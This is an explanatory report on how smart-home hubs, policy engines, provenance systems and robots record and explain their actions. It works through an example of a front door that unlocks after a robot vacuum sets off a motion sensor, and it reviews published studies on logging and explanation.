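A hub can record the inputs, rule and result of each decision without showing its administrator the cause, because one decision often depends on what another rule or device did a moment earlier. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) describes a case with three sensible rules in one apartment. One rule starts a robot vacuum on a schedule. Another turns on a "presence" flag, a stored yes-or-no value, whenever the motion sensor in the entrance hall detects movement. A third unlocks the front door when the flag comes on during the day. While the apartment is empty, the vacuum sets off the hall sensor, so the flag comes on and the door unlocks.

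Suppose this happens in the flat of the woman with dementia while she is at a day centre. The vacuum starts at 11:00 and reaches the hall at 11:06, and the door unlocks a second later. At 11:30 her daughter sees in the app that the lock is open. If each device keeps its own log, she can find three entries: the vacuum began cleaning at 11:00, the sensor detected motion at 11:06 and the lock opened at 11:06. All three are correct, but they would also fit a carer opening the door with a key and then walking past the sensor. To tell which happened, the daughter needs a log that links each event to the event that caused it.

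### Following the door back through one hub

Home Assistant, free software that runs home hubs, calls its rules automations and keeps a trace of each run. According to Home Assistant's *Testing automations*, the trace shows which trigger started the automation, whether each condition passed, what each action did and which variables changed. It also includes a copy of the automation's configuration at the time of the run.

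The daughter would start by selecting the 11:06 entry in the lock's activity list, which opens a dialog showing what caused the change. Home Assistant's *Troubleshooting automations* lists possible causes, including an automation, a person using the app, and an integration (the software that connects Home Assistant to a device or service). Here the dialog would name the rule "Unlock on Presence" and link to its trace, which would show that the flag had come on, the daytime condition had passed and the unlock action had run.

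She still has to find out why the flag came on. The flag's activity entry lists the rule "Entrance Presence", whose trace leads to the hall sensor. The trail probably ends there with the message "No cause was recorded for this activity", because the reading came from a device, not a rule. The same message can appear when someone presses a button on a device or uses the manufacturer's app, so she learns little from it.

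Traces also cover runs that took no action. If the vacuum had cleaned at nine in the evening, the list would show a run of the unlock rule marked "Stopped because a condition failed". From that entry, the daughter could tell that the rule would have opened the door a few hours earlier. Some triggers record a trace when they detect a relevant change but do not start the automation. Home Assistant marks these traces "Did not trigger" and stores them separately, so they never displace the traces of actual runs. They help administrators find out why a device failed to act when it should have.

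A completed run does not prove that the bolt moved. If a device is offline, Home Assistant usually skips it and writes a warning in a different log. If the rule's author has turned on "Continue on error", the run finishes even if an action fails, although the trace includes the error.

A trace that begins with "motion detected" shows that the sensor's state changed in Home Assistant, but it does not prove that the sensor sent a message. An administrator can also change the state by hand to test a rule, and every automation that depends on that sensor then actually runs.

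### Context identifiers

Home Assistant also links events through contexts. A context is a set of three identifiers that the software attaches to a change and to everything that results from it. The *id* identifies the context, the *parent_id* identifies the earlier context that led to it, and the *user_id* identifies the person who started the change, if known. An automation always begins a new context and stores the old one as its parent, so its actions do not inherit the permissions of whoever set it off.

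In the flat, the identifiers might look like this, with letters in place of the long codes that the software uses:

| Time | Event | id | parent_id | user_id |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | The cleaning rule starts the vacuum | A | empty | empty |
| 11:06:12 | The hall sensor changes to "detected" | B | empty | empty |
| 11:06:12 | Entrance Presence turns on the flag | C | B | empty |
| 11:06:13 | Unlock on Presence unlocks the door | D | C | empty |

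The daughter can follow the parent links from D to C to B. This rules out the story about the carer with the key, because the motion came first and caused the unlocking. It also shows that nobody unlocked the door from Home Assistant's own screens, since that would normally leave a user_id. But nothing in Home Assistant's data connects B to A. The system sent a command to the vacuum and received a signal from a sensor six minutes later.

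Not every trigger creates a context, so an empty parent_id can mean either that nothing came before the event or that the software did not record the earlier event. Home Assistant also has no built-in way for an automation to look up the original cause of a context. Someone has to follow the chain one parent at a time, using database queries from the documentation to find the identifiers. The hub therefore cannot easily include the original cause in the alert it sends to the daughter's phone, where she would most want it.

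### How quickly the evidence disappears

By default, Home Assistant keeps only the last five traces of each automation. Every run counts, even one that stops at once because a condition fails. Suppose the mother comes home at noon and passes the hall sensor six times before her daughter investigates that evening. The 11:06 trace of Entrance Presence is then gone. If the flag stayed on all afternoon, the unlock rule did not run again, so its trace survives. The daughter can still see that the flag opened the door and that Entrance Presence set the flag, but she can no longer see what triggered Entrance Presence. In a chain like this one, the rule closest to the sensor runs most often, so its traces are lost first.

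An administrator can raise the number of stored traces only by editing the automation's text configuration, because the visual editor has no field for it. A relative who built the rules in the visual editor may never find the option. The person who sets up the hub should raise the limit on the first day for any rule that can open a door.

Home Assistant saves its traces when it shuts down normally and reloads them when it starts. A power cut or crash erases all traces recorded since the last restart. An automation written directly in a configuration file has no available traces unless its author gave it an id. A restart also cancels any automation that is waiting out a delay. If a rule unlocks the door and then waits five minutes to lock it again, a restart during the wait leaves the door unlocked.

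Administrators who get stuck often share a trace on a forum. The file can contain passwords and a person's location, so they have to remove these first.

### A separate component that gives permission

In the flat, any rule that can send an "unlock" command can open the door, and no part of the system checks whether the door should open. A policy engine is a separate program that adds this check. It compares each request against a set of rules and returns a decision, which it can also log.

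The standards body OASIS describes the arrangement in version 3.0 of its eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML), which it designed for the security policies of large organisations. An enforcement point guards the resource, and a decision point evaluates the policy. Applied to the flat, the process would run as follows:

1. The rule Unlock on Presence asks to open the door.
2. The enforcement point, a program on the hub that controls the lock, passes the request on together with facts such as the time and the state of the flag.
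3. The decision point asks for any further facts it needs, for example whether the mother's phone is at home.
4. It evaluates the policy and returns "permit" or "deny", or reports that no rule applied or that an error prevented a decision.
5. The enforcement point unlocks the door or refuses.

Open Policy Agent is an open-source policy engine that software companies can build into their own systems. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* gives a sample entry for a request to read someone's salary, but the same fields would suit a door. The two entries below are invented. Between them, the care agency has added a rule that refuses to unlock the door on presence alone when the mother's phone is away:

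| Field | Permitted unlocking | Refused unlocking |
|---|---|---|
| decision_id | 7f21 | 9c04 |
| timestamp | 3 June, 11:06:13 | 4 June, 11:06:13 |
| requested_by | The hub's address | The hub's address |
| path (the policy consulted) | home/front_door/unlock | home/front_door/unlock |
| revision (the policy version) | 14 | 15 |
| input | Request from Unlock on Presence; flag on; phone away | Request from Unlock on Presence; flag on; phone away |
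| ids (rules that applied) | presence-in-daytime | refuse-if-phone-away |
| result | true | false |

The door opened on Tuesday and stayed shut on Wednesday with identical inputs, so only the policy version and the rule explain the difference. An engineer can also use the inputs and the version number to rerun the decision and check that it gives the same result.

The *ids* field lists only rules that evaluated successfully and to which the policy's writers gave an identifier. If a policy refuses every request that no rule permits, the entry for a refusal may contain no rule to look up. The agency would do better to write the refusal as a separate rule, as in the example.

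This log shows the rule and its version clearly, but it identifies the device less well than the Home Assistant trace because the policy engine evaluates only the facts that the hub sends. In the permitted entry, the flag was on, the rule applied and the decision was correct under version 14, but the entry mentions no sensor or vacuum. The hub could send the vacuum's status with each request, but someone would first have to think of the vacuum as a possible cause.

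Nor does the result "true" show that the bolt moved, which the enforcement point has to record.

### When rules disagree

A policy often contains several rules that apply to the same request, so XACML requires the policy's author to choose how to combine them. Under "deny-overrides", a single refusal outweighs any number of permissions. Under "permit-overrides", a single permission is enough to allow the request. Under "first-applicable", the first rule in the list that applies to the request determines the result.

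Suppose the agency's policy for the mother's flat has one rule that keeps the front door locked at night and another that unlocks it when the smoke sensor triggers. In a fire at 02:14, deny-overrides would keep the door locked, even though it seems the cautious choice for a lock. First-applicable would unlock the door if the fire rule came first. A log entry that listed both rules without the combining method would not show why the door stayed locked or unlocked. The policy version in the log must therefore cover the combining method and the order of the rules as well as their wording.

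### Making the record a condition of the action

XACML lets a policy attach obligations to an access decision. An obligation is an action that the enforcement point must carry out along with the decision, such as writing a log entry. If the enforcement point cannot interpret or carry out an obligation, it must refuse access. A policy could therefore let carers unlock the door only if the hub records who did it.

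webfarmr.eu's *What is a XACML Obligation?* gives an example from hospitals. A doctor who needs a restricted medical record in an emergency can set an emergency flag and gain access, and an obligation then makes the system log that the doctor used this route. The log discourages doctors from declaring emergencies out of curiosity. A care agency could treat an emergency override of a lock in the same way.

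The strictness of obligations is also dangerous for a door. If the fire rule carries an obligation to notify the daughter and the internet connection is down, the hub must keep the door locked. XACML has a milder category, advice, which the enforcement point may ignore. A sensible fire rule would make the message to the daughter advice and let the hub write any required log entry to its own storage.

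Version 3.0 defines no standard obligations, so the policy's author and the enforcement point's developer must agree on what each obligation means. An OASIS committee draft of version 4.0, dated 9 September 2024, merges obligations and advice into a single element called a notice, with a marker to show which kind it is.

Open Policy Agent treats its log less strictly. If the collecting server fails to accept a batch of entries, the program queues the batch and tries again. But an operator can set a maximum number of entries per second, and the program discards any above it. An operator can also write rules that omit whole classes of decision, and one example in the documentation omits requests that the policy allowed. That saves space in a busy computing service, where refusals are often the interesting cases. For a front door, the same rule would omit the unlocking that the daughter wants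 to investigate. The removal of private details is more visible, since each entry lists the erased or masked fields.

### Why device-by-device logs cannot answer "why"

Many homes have products from several companies, each with its own log. *Fear and Logging in the Internet of Things* (Wang, Hassan and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the logs of several home platforms and found none good enough to diagnose an attack. Most platforms kept a separate log for each device. Some listed all events together but did not connect them. One platform's log could show that a camera detected motion at 11:13, but not why a light came on at 11:14.

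The daughter needs provenance, the recorded history behind an action, because timing alone doesn't show what caused it. Two events a minute apart may be unrelated, and a cause may come weeks before its effect. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general format for provenance. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing, which others can use to judge its quality or reliability.

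The format has three kinds of node. An entity is a piece of data or another thing, such as the event "motion detected". An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as one run of a rule. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened, and according to the documentation of prov, a programming library for the format, it can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. Labelled links join the nodes, and most of them point back in time. The unlocking in the flat would produce this chain:

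| Step | Type | Link | Earlier step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock command | Activity | wasInformedBy | Run of Unlock on Presence |
| Run of Unlock on Presence | Activity | used | Event "flag on" |
| Event "flag on" | Entity | wasGeneratedBy | Run of Entrance Presence |
| Run of Entrance Presence | Activity | used | Event "motion detected" |
| Event "motion detected" | Entity | wasGeneratedBy | Processing of a message from the hall sensor |

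Further links would connect each step to its agent (the lock, one of the two rules or the sensor). Unlike Home Assistant's contexts, the format records the type of each connection, so a reader can tell whether a rule only ran after another or used the data the other produced. Because the format is general, records from several platforms can also form a single graph.

### How ProvThings builds the chain

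Wang and colleagues built ProvThings to collect such records from a real platform, Samsung's SmartThings. At the time, SmartThings ran two kinds of small program in Samsung's cloud. Apps contained the automations, and device handlers translated between the platform and each model of device. Modifying hundreds of manufacturers' products was impractical, so the researchers modified these programs instead. Before an app or handler went to the cloud, their tool inserted instructions into its source code. When the program ran, those instructions sent a record of what it was doing to a separate server, which assembled the graph.

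Recording every instruction would have produced a huge, unreadable graph, so Wang and colleagues defined sources and sinks. A source is sensitive data that enters the program, such as the state of a lock, a sensor event or something a user typed. A sink is a sensitive operation, such as unlocking a door, sending a text message or contacting a website. The tool finds the parts of the program that can reach a sink. It then works backwards from each sink to find the lines that affected the data it used, and adds recording instructions only to those lines.

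One example is an app that sends the state of a lock to a web server. The tool follows the lock's value as the app copies it into a message and posts the message. It ignores a line that prints the same event for programmers, because printing is not a sink. For an average app of 280 lines, the selective method added 24 lines, while recording everything added 108.

Selective recording also saved storage. After 168,000 events, it had produced 89 megabytes, compared with 219 for full recording. The platform's ordinary event log took 29 megabytes for the same events but contained no causal links. Wang and colleagues estimate that a very active home produces about 500 events a day, or 260 kilobytes of records. At that rate, a year of records would take about 95 megabytes, so limited space is a weak reason for keeping only five traces.

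### What the tests showed

Wang and colleagues tested whether ProvThings' graphs were complete by writing apps that carried out 26 known kinds of attack, including one that stole a door's PIN code and one that raised a false alarm. Two of the researchers, one who had written the attacks and one who had not seen the code before, worked out by hand what the correct graph for each attack should contain. ProvThings reproduced every node and link in all 26 cases. The graphs ranged from six nodes for an unwanted unlocking to 173 for an attack using flashing lights. This is strong evidence that the tool records what it should from programs of this kind. The researchers did not test whether a homeowner could read the graphs, leaving user studies for later.

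The tool also slowed the apps' responses. In tests with physical devices, it lengthened the response by 5.3% for an app that sounded a siren and 4.5% for one that sent a text message. The often-quoted figure of about 5% comes from these two apps. Across 236 apps in a simulator, the average increase was 20.6%, or about 75 milliseconds, which nobody would notice at a front door. But a device that has to react within milliseconds, such as an exoskeleton correcting a stumble, would need a method that keeps the recording out of the control loop.

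### Causes from a month before

Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented burglary. Alice came home to find her door open and some belongings gone, with no sign of forced entry. She had installed an app that locked the door and switched on a camera when everyone left, but her copy contained hidden code. On 1 April, the code contacted an attacker's website and stored the word "unlock" and a time for the attack. On 1 May, another app set the house to "Away", the hidden code started a timer, and the door opened.

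An investigator at the platform searches the graph for everything that led to the unlock command. One path leads back through the timer and the "Away" setting, and another leads through the stored word to the website. A log that covered only the day of the theft would have missed the download. Searching forwards, the investigator finds that the hidden code sent a text message to a disposable phone and requested its next instruction.

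The same kind of search helps with ordinary faults. A customer on a SmartThings forum had a kitchen light that kept turning off at random. If the graph contains no "off" command for those times, the fault is probably in the light. Another customer had set a switch to turn off after two minutes, but it stayed on. The graph would have shown a timer set to 2,000. The customer apparently thought the unit was milliseconds, but it was seconds, so the switch would have stayed on for over half an hour.

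In one of the attacks, a malicious lighting app can falsely report that the smoke detector has detected smoke. This triggers the mother's fire rule, or any other rule that responds to smoke, just as a real event would. Home Assistant's trace and a policy engine's log would both show a smoke event followed by unlocking, as the rule specifies. The ProvThings graph would show that the false event came from the lighting app rather than from a message sent by the detector.

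All of this assumes that the devices and the platform have not been compromised. Wang and colleagues say that a compromised device can send false messages and produce a false graph, and they do not address attacks that bypass the platform's normal commands. Their method also needs the apps' source code, so they expect it to be most useful to companies that run platforms. Someone could also alter the records afterwards, which is a separate problem that calls for tamper-evident logs.

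### Spoken commands and outside services

In *Why Are Conversational Assistants Still Black Boxes?* (2023), Huynh, Seymour and colleagues modified Mycroft, an open-source voice assistant, to record in the W3C format how it got from a spoken request to an action. Unlike a motion sensor, a voice assistant has to interpret what the person wanted and choose an app to do it. An error at either step can open the wrong door even if every later step works correctly.

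Huynh and colleagues' prototype records a voice assistant's actions using four templates, which are small provenance graphs with blanks. The templates cover the intention the assistant inferred from the request, the app it called and the data that app sent out, the assistant's response, and each piece of personal data. While the assistant runs, the prototype stores only the values for the blanks. It builds the full graph when someone asks a question, such as "Which services got my personal data?", and then speaks an answer. The prototype shows that an audit trail for a voice assistant needs no new technology, and the researchers conclude that companies leave it out for business reasons.

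Apps for Amazon's Alexa run on their developers' own servers, so Amazon cannot see where data goes once an app has received it. Amazon could log which request led an app to ask for personal data, but it would be up to the developer to record anything further. It is also harder to identify who caused an action, because voice assistants often act on a command from anyone within earshot. If a visitor tells the assistant to open the door, the log may show only that the command came through the kitchen speaker, not who gave it.

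Huynh and colleagues also suggest using the records to learn a household's habits. Their example is a garage door that normally opens for a few minutes at about eight in the morning and six in the evening on weekdays. The system could alert the owner if the door opened at night or stayed open much longer than usual. In the flat, such an alert could report that the front door had unlocked while the mother was out, even if nobody knew the cause.

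### The link that no program contains

Even a complete ProvThings graph of the unlocking would stop at the message from the hall sensor, because the vacuum affected the sensor by driving past it, and no line of code represents that. Later research has therefore tried to describe how devices affect one another through the rooms they share. According to Marghalani and colleagues, IoTSafe (2021) covers these physical effects within one platform and IoTMediator (2023) across several, but both rely on models of device behaviour that someone has to supply in advance.

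The SHACR system represents the home as a graph of rooms, devices, rules and physical effects. One link records that a running vacuum affects the motion sensor, so a search can trace the path from the cleaning schedule to the front door before anyone switches the rules on. A language model reads the relevant part of the graph, identifies rules that conflict, explains the path and suggests a repair, which a person must approve.

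Marghalani and colleagues tested it on 203 rules in 70 simulated apartments, where 88 of the rules were involved in a conflict. With only the text of the rules, the language model made 60 errors, missing 46 of the 88 rules and wrongly flagging 14 harmless ones. When the same model also had the map, it made 38 errors, missing 18 and wrongly flagging 20. The model, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from May 2025, and stronger models may guess more of these links without a map. But any model without a map would still have to guess where the vacuum drives, because that isn't in the text of the rules.

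SHACR found 20 of the 26 conflicts that, like the vacuum's, ran through a chain of devices. It found only 16 of the 31 in which one rule set off another by changing the conditions in a room, as when a heater warms a room until a motorised window opens. With seven worked examples in its instructions, the system raised no false alarms, but Marghalani and colleagues warn that this result is probably too optimistic for real homes because the examples closely matched the test.

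The map shows only possible causes, so the daughter would need to combine it with the logs to find out what happened on a particular day. The map shows that the vacuum can set off the sensor, the vacuum's log shows that it was cleaning at 11:06, and the context identifiers show that the sensor's signal led to the unlocking. To confirm the cause, she can disable the unlock rule, send the vacuum through the hall and check whether the flag comes on.

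If it does, she could set the hub to ignore motion in the hall while the vacuum is cleaning. The door would then stay locked, but the presence flag would also miss a carer who arrived during the cleaning. It might be better to require a second sign that someone is home before the door unlocks, such as the mother's phone, provided it is charged.

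## How is a log turned into an answer to "why did it do that?"

Suppose the daughter has tested the vacuum and knows the whole chain of causes behind the open door, from the cleaning schedule to the unlock rule. If the care manager asks her why the door opened, any link in the chain would be a true answer, but the useful one depends on what he wants to know. If he is wondering why it opened while nobody was home, the answer is the vacuum. If he is wondering why it stayed locked when the vacuum ran at nine the evening before, the answer is that the unlock rule only works by day.

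People who ask "why" usually have a comparison like this in mind, even if they don't say so. Researchers who study explanation call what happened the fact and what the person expected instead the foil. An explanation that compares the two is called contrastive. A log contains only facts, so a program that answers "why" has to find out or guess what the reader expected, then give only the causes that made the difference.

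### Nine kinds of question

Lim and Dey, in *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application* (2011), list the questions that a system should be able to answer if it acts on what it senses. Applied to the flat, their list looks like this:

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| What | Is the front door locked? |
| Why | Why did the door unlock at 11:06? |
| Why not | Why did it not unlock for the carer at eight in the evening? |
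| How to | Under what conditions does the door unlock? |
| What if | Would it unlock if the carer came at seven in the morning? |
| Inputs | Which readings affect the presence flag? |
| Outputs | What other values can the flag have? |
| Certainty | How confident is the hub that somebody is home? |
| Description | What does "presence" mean? |

A good log is enough to answer "what" and "why" questions. "How to" and "what if" questions concern events that may never have happened, so the program also needs the policy, and for "what if" it needs a way to run the policy's rules on invented inputs. "Why not" questions require both the log and the policy. For example, the log shows that the flag was on at 8 p.m., but the rule also required it to be daytime.

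Lim and Dey tried out their list in Laksa, an app that estimated whether its user was free to be contacted. It based its estimate on the user's location, movement, surrounding sounds, ringer setting and calendar, and on who was asking. The raw explanations were too technical for most people, so Lim and Dey shortened them and renamed the measurements. "Spectral entropy" became "pitch pureness", and "low-energy frame rate" became "periods of silence". They accepted that this could make the explanations less complete.

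They offered "what if" questions only about a person's overall availability, because nobody can deliberately change the entropy of a sound. A home hub could likewise let the daughter try different hours for the unlock rule, but not different voltages in the hall sensor.

Participants tested Laksa by acting out scenarios around a university campus, such as a phone ringing loudly while its owner looked for a book in the library. They then used the app to work out what had happened, thinking aloud as they went. They used the explanations differently depending on their goals, and some had trouble because they lacked background knowledge or approached the problem in an unhelpful way. Users also have to know which of the nine questions on the app's menu to ask.

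An earlier experiment gives some support for answering the two most obvious questions, "why" and "why not". In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) tested over 200 people and found that answers to these questions improved their understanding of the system.

### Causal answers from rules

Explanations are easiest to generate in homes that run on rules, because the program can read the conditions directly. *SmartEx* (Sadeghi, Herbold and colleagues, 2024) presents software that generates such explanations and can work with Home Assistant. Its basic answer is a causal explanation, which gives the conditions that led to the device's present state, for example, "The meeting room door is locked because it is before 8:30 a.m."

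For the mother's front door, such a program would look up the lock's current and previous states, find the rule that caused the change, and turn that rule's conditions into a sentence such as "The front door is unlocked because the presence flag is on and it is daytime."

SmartEx adapts its answers to the recipient and the situation, and can vary the level of detail, because Sadeghi and colleagues object to giving every reader the same explanation. In the flat, the mother might be told only that the hub had detected somebody at home, while a technician would also get the names of the rule and the sensor.

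A causal explanation may still leave the daughter unsure what to do, because she has learned that two conditions held, but not which of them she could change or whether changing it would be enough. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2024) takes a step towards answering these questions. It extends SmartEx with a component that works out the foil, the state the user probably expected.

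### Searching for the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation says what would have had to be different for the foil to occur. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, describe a method for generating one in a rule-based home and add it to SmartEx. They assume that every rule has a priority and that, when several rules apply at once, the one with the highest priority runs. Their method depends on two kinds of rule:

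- A *disturbing rule* is one whose conditions are true at the moment and which prevents the foil.
- An *appropriate rule* is one whose action would put the device in the expected state, whether or not its conditions are true at the moment.

The method covers three kinds of surprise. A device may change when the user expected it to stay as it was, as when the front door unlocks in an empty flat. It may stay as it was when the user expected a change, as when the door fails to unlock for a carer. Or it may change to the wrong state, as when the heating drops to 16 degrees and the user expected 20. In each case the program goes through roughly these steps:

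1. It identifies the device, looks up its states and gets the foil from the contrastive component.
2. It collects the disturbing and appropriate rules for that device.
3. It works out what prevented the foil. Perhaps no appropriate rule was active, or one was active but a disturbing rule outranked it.
4. It calculates the changes that would remove the obstacle. To activate a rule, all its false conditions must become true. To stop a rule, it is enough to make one true condition false. The program also checks whether another rule could bring about the change, or would immediately undo it.
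5. It discards changes that the user cannot make, such as different weather, if there are others that the user can make. It also discards any solution that needs more than three changes.
6. It ranks the remaining solutions, preferring those with few changes and few side effects on the rest of the home. It also favours conditions that occurred recently, and it would rather undo an unusual event than a normal one.

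The program then puts the best solution into a fixed sentence pattern. For the front door, the disturbing rule is Unlock on Presence, which requires that the presence flag is on and that it is daytime. Nobody can change the time of day, so the answer might be "The front door would be locked if the presence flag had not been on." The method can trace the flag back to the rule that set it and then to the hall sensor, but, like the logs, it cannot trace the cause back to the vacuum.

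### The lamp that would have stayed on

Trapp and colleagues illustrate the method with a woman called Alice, who walks into her living room and finds the lamp on. She wanted the room dark, so the fact is "lamp on" and the foil is "lamp off". Four rules control the lamp:

| Rule | Type | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 p.m., turn the lamp on | Disturbing | 4 |
| If the sun has set, turn the lamp on | Disturbing | 2 |
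| If it is sunny, turn the lamp off | Appropriate | 1 |
| If the room is empty, turn the lamp off | Appropriate | 3 |

The candidate changes are sunny weather, a time before 5 p.m., the sun still being up and an empty room. Alice can bring about only the last of these, so the program outputs, "The lamp would have been off if the room had been empty."

With the priorities in the example, this answer is false. The empty-room rule has priority 3, and the two disturbing rules have priorities 4 and 2. Whether a high or a low number takes precedence, one of the disturbing rules outranks the empty-room rule, so the lamp would stay on even if Alice left the room. The correct answer is that nothing within her control would have made the rules turn the lamp off.

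A program could catch this kind of error by testing each explanation before showing it. It would set the room to "empty" in a simulation, run the four rules and check whether the lamp turned off. The method already simulates the side effects of proposed changes, so this would be a small addition.

Even with different priorities, the advice would be little help to Alice, who presumably wanted to sit in the dark. The method treats a change as controllable if the user can make it, even if it would defeat the user's purpose. It also considers only changes to the state of the home, not changes to the rules. That may suit a guest, but an administrator can edit the rules. Alice would probably rather learn that the 5 p.m. rule and the sunset rule both turn on the lamp, and that she would have to change both.

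### What 17 people preferred

Trapp and colleagues compared the two types of explanation in 15-minute interviews with 17 people recruited through personal contacts. Each participant saw six illustrated scenes in which a home or office did something confusing, and for each scene ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation and no explanation.

Participants had no clear overall preference between causal and counterfactual explanations. They ranked causal explanations first slightly more often, but also last more often. They tended to choose causal explanations when they were short of time, and counterfactual ones when they strongly wanted an explanation or wanted to change what the device was doing. "No explanation" was generally the least popular choice.

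At the end, participants also rated both types for clarity of language and usefulness of content. Causal explanations averaged 4.24 for clarity and counterfactual ones 2.94. For usefulness, counterfactual explanations averaged 3.65 and causal ones 3.53. With 17 participants, the usefulness gap is two points in total, so one person could have produced it. The clarity gap is 22 points, which is harder to dismiss, and awkward wording helps explain it. The counterfactual answer about the locked meeting room, for example, said "if it was not before 8:30 a.m.", where "after 8:30" would have been simpler.

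The findings about context are weaker still. Causal explanations did especially well in the first scenes, which also had time pressure or simple events, so participants may have chosen them partly because the task was new. Trapp and colleagues report that people liked counterfactual explanations more when they could act on them. But the researchers count the locked meeting room as a case where the user could act, although nobody can change the time. They count the air conditioning as a case where the user could not act, although its explanation mentions a door and windows.

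The researchers also told participants that every explanation was correct, and nobody had to fix anything. The study gives a reason to offer both types, but it therefore cannot show which one helps an administrator correct a rule.

### A "why" button for robots

A robot usually must choose among several ways of doing a task, and a single rule may not explain what it did. Many research robots use a design called belief-desire-intention (BDI). *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes beliefs as the robot's internal knowledge or assumptions, goals as the results it should achieve, and intentions as the plans it has committed to. All three are stored data, and a belief can be wrong. When something changes, the program searches its library for a plan that fits the change and the current beliefs.

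Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, use this structure to answer users' questions. The IEEE draft standard asks for such a function at level 3 for end users. The researchers began with a tool that helps programmers find faults by recording every important event while a robot's program runs. In their example log, it takes seven entries to record that a robot has adopted the goal of holding some rubble. An end user needs a small selection of these entries, so the program works backwards from the action and keeps only the events that connect directly:

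- The robot performed an action because the program had selected a plan that contained it.
- The program selected the plan because a certain event had occurred and the plan's condition matched the robot's beliefs.
- The robot held a belief because a sensor had reported it, a plan had added it or a programmer had supplied it at the start.

At each step, the program looks for the most recent event that fits. A robot may switch between several tasks, so each task has a number to keep the program from explaining an action with a plan from another task.

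This chain could go back to when the robot was switched on. Koeman and colleagues therefore stop it at the reason for choosing a plan or starting a task, and let the user click for more. In their example, someone who asks why the robot lifted the rubble can click on part of the answer to see why the robot believed it was at position (5, 5). A dictionary written for each application turns the program's internal terms into ordinary phrases.

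Suppose a care robot enters the mother's bedroom at three in the morning. The daughter presses the button and reads that the robot chose the plan "check on resident" because it believed her mother might have fallen. She clicks on the belief and sees that the bed sensor reported an empty bed. Her mother had gone to the bathroom, as she does most nights. The daughter now knows that the sensor worked and that the plan's condition needs changing, perhaps to make the robot wait ten minutes.

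Koeman and colleagues showed the button's explanations to the developers of a drone program for inspecting oil rigs and wind farms, who said the explanations would be useful to their expert users. The researchers had not yet formally evaluated the button.

They also left "why not" questions for later. These are harder to answer because an action may be missing from the log for many reasons, including the failure of an earlier step in the plan. The button leaves out successful earlier steps because users rarely count them as reasons, but a failed step could be what the daughter needs to know.

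*Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (2020) includes "why not" questions. In its sample dialogues, a person asks why the robot did not pick up a white block, and why it believed the block was under a green can. The robot traces the belief to having observed the can on top of the block. In another dialogue, the robot gives the correct answer only after learning something about cause and effect that it hadn't known. A robot with an incomplete model of its surroundings can therefore have a complete log and still be unable to explain what it did.

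### Questions about a whole month

Administrators often want to know about a pattern over time, such as how often a care robot went into the bedroom last month. *Interpretability of a Service Robot* (Perera and Veloso, 2018) describes a program that lets users ask such questions of the CoBots, robots that run errands in a university building. The robots' logs record messages on more than 50 topics, from battery voltage to button presses, but the program answers questions from a much smaller index that lists each task with its details, duration and distance.

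The program turns a question into an operation and filters. For example, "How long does it usually take you to escort visitors to the lab?" becomes the average duration of escort tasks with the lab as their destination. Other operations find the largest or smallest value, add values up, count tasks, list them or check whether any exist. If the program does not recognize a phrase, it prompts the user for the meaning and stores the answer.

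Perera and Veloso tested this on 133 questions from 20 people. The program started with no stored phrases, and by the end it was handling at least five out of every seven questions without asking for help or making a mistake. That was a fair result for 2018, though current language models are much better at interpreting questions. Their more lasting idea is what they call a checkable answer, which gives the user enough detail to verify the result. When someone asks about the robot's shortest task, the answer includes the date, the offices the robot passed and the time at each one, as well as the duration of 42 seconds.

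In one of their examples, a robot reports that it performed 14 escort tasks lasting 2,163 seconds in total, with an average of 145.50 seconds. But 2,163 divided by 14 is 154.5, so two digits were probably swapped. A reader can notice the error only because the report gives the number of tasks and the total time as well as the average.

These answers mostly cover how long, how far or how often a robot did something. They do not explain why it chose one action over another, but an administrator can use them to decide which actions to ask about. If the count shows that the care robot entered the bedroom on 26 nights out of 30, the daughter has good reason to press the "why" button for one of those nights.

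### When the device has learned to recognise activities

So far, the explanations have relied on written rules or plans. Some homes also use activity recognition, in which a trained model assigns a label such as "sleeping" or "cooking" to sensor data, and a rule then acts on the label. If the lights go out while the mother is watching television, the program can report exactly that the rule turned them off because the label was "sleeping". The model assigned that label because of a pattern in the readings from many sensors, and no written rule describes that pattern.

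In *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems*, Das, Nishimura and colleagues (2021) tried to explain the second part to remote caregivers. They trained a model on 92 days of data from a home with 33 sensors, covering ten types of activity. The model missed about a third of the activities on average and correctly identified only 38% of meals, which a caregiver would particularly want to know about.

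They then applied several methods that estimate which readings most influenced a label. One, LIME, makes small changes to the input, measures how the model's output changes, and fits a simpler model to the results. Another, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory to calculate how much each reading contributed. A template turns the top three readings into a sentence. For example, the label might be "leaving home" because the front door was open at 14:01, the living room showed no movement 13 minutes later, and the front door was open again a minute after that.

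This sentence explains only one classification. The model has no rule that these three events mean someone is leaving home, and the same events might get a different label on another day if other sensors give different readings. The daughter therefore cannot safely use the sentence to predict what the home will do tomorrow, although she could use the conditions of the unlock rule that way.

Das and colleagues report that 92% of SHAP's explanations were "accurate", meaning that at least one of the three readings in the explanation came from a sensor the researchers considered plausible for the activity, such as a bathroom sensor for bathing. They say that this does not measure whether the explanation captures how the model works. If the model had used the kitchen thermostat to decide that someone was asleep, an explanation that revealed this would have counted as inaccurate, even though it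 would have helped an administrator see that the model was relying on poor evidence.

The researchers next asked 144 people online to imagine that they were looking after Pat, a person with dementia who lived elsewhere. For each activity, participants saw the bare label and four explanations, and chose the one they preferred. They chose an explanation 84.3% of the time. This is weak evidence that people prefer explanations, because four of the five options were explanations and random choice would have produced one 80% of the time.

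The effects on trust are more informative. Compared with the label alone, SHAP made participants more confident that the home could track Pat's activities. LIME made them less likely to believe that the home had identified the activity correctly, even though every label in the study was correct. One explanation that caused doubt gave the temperature near the bathroom as evidence of cooking. Participants preferred a version of LIME that added how long each sensor had been active, even though it also lowered their belief in correct labels.

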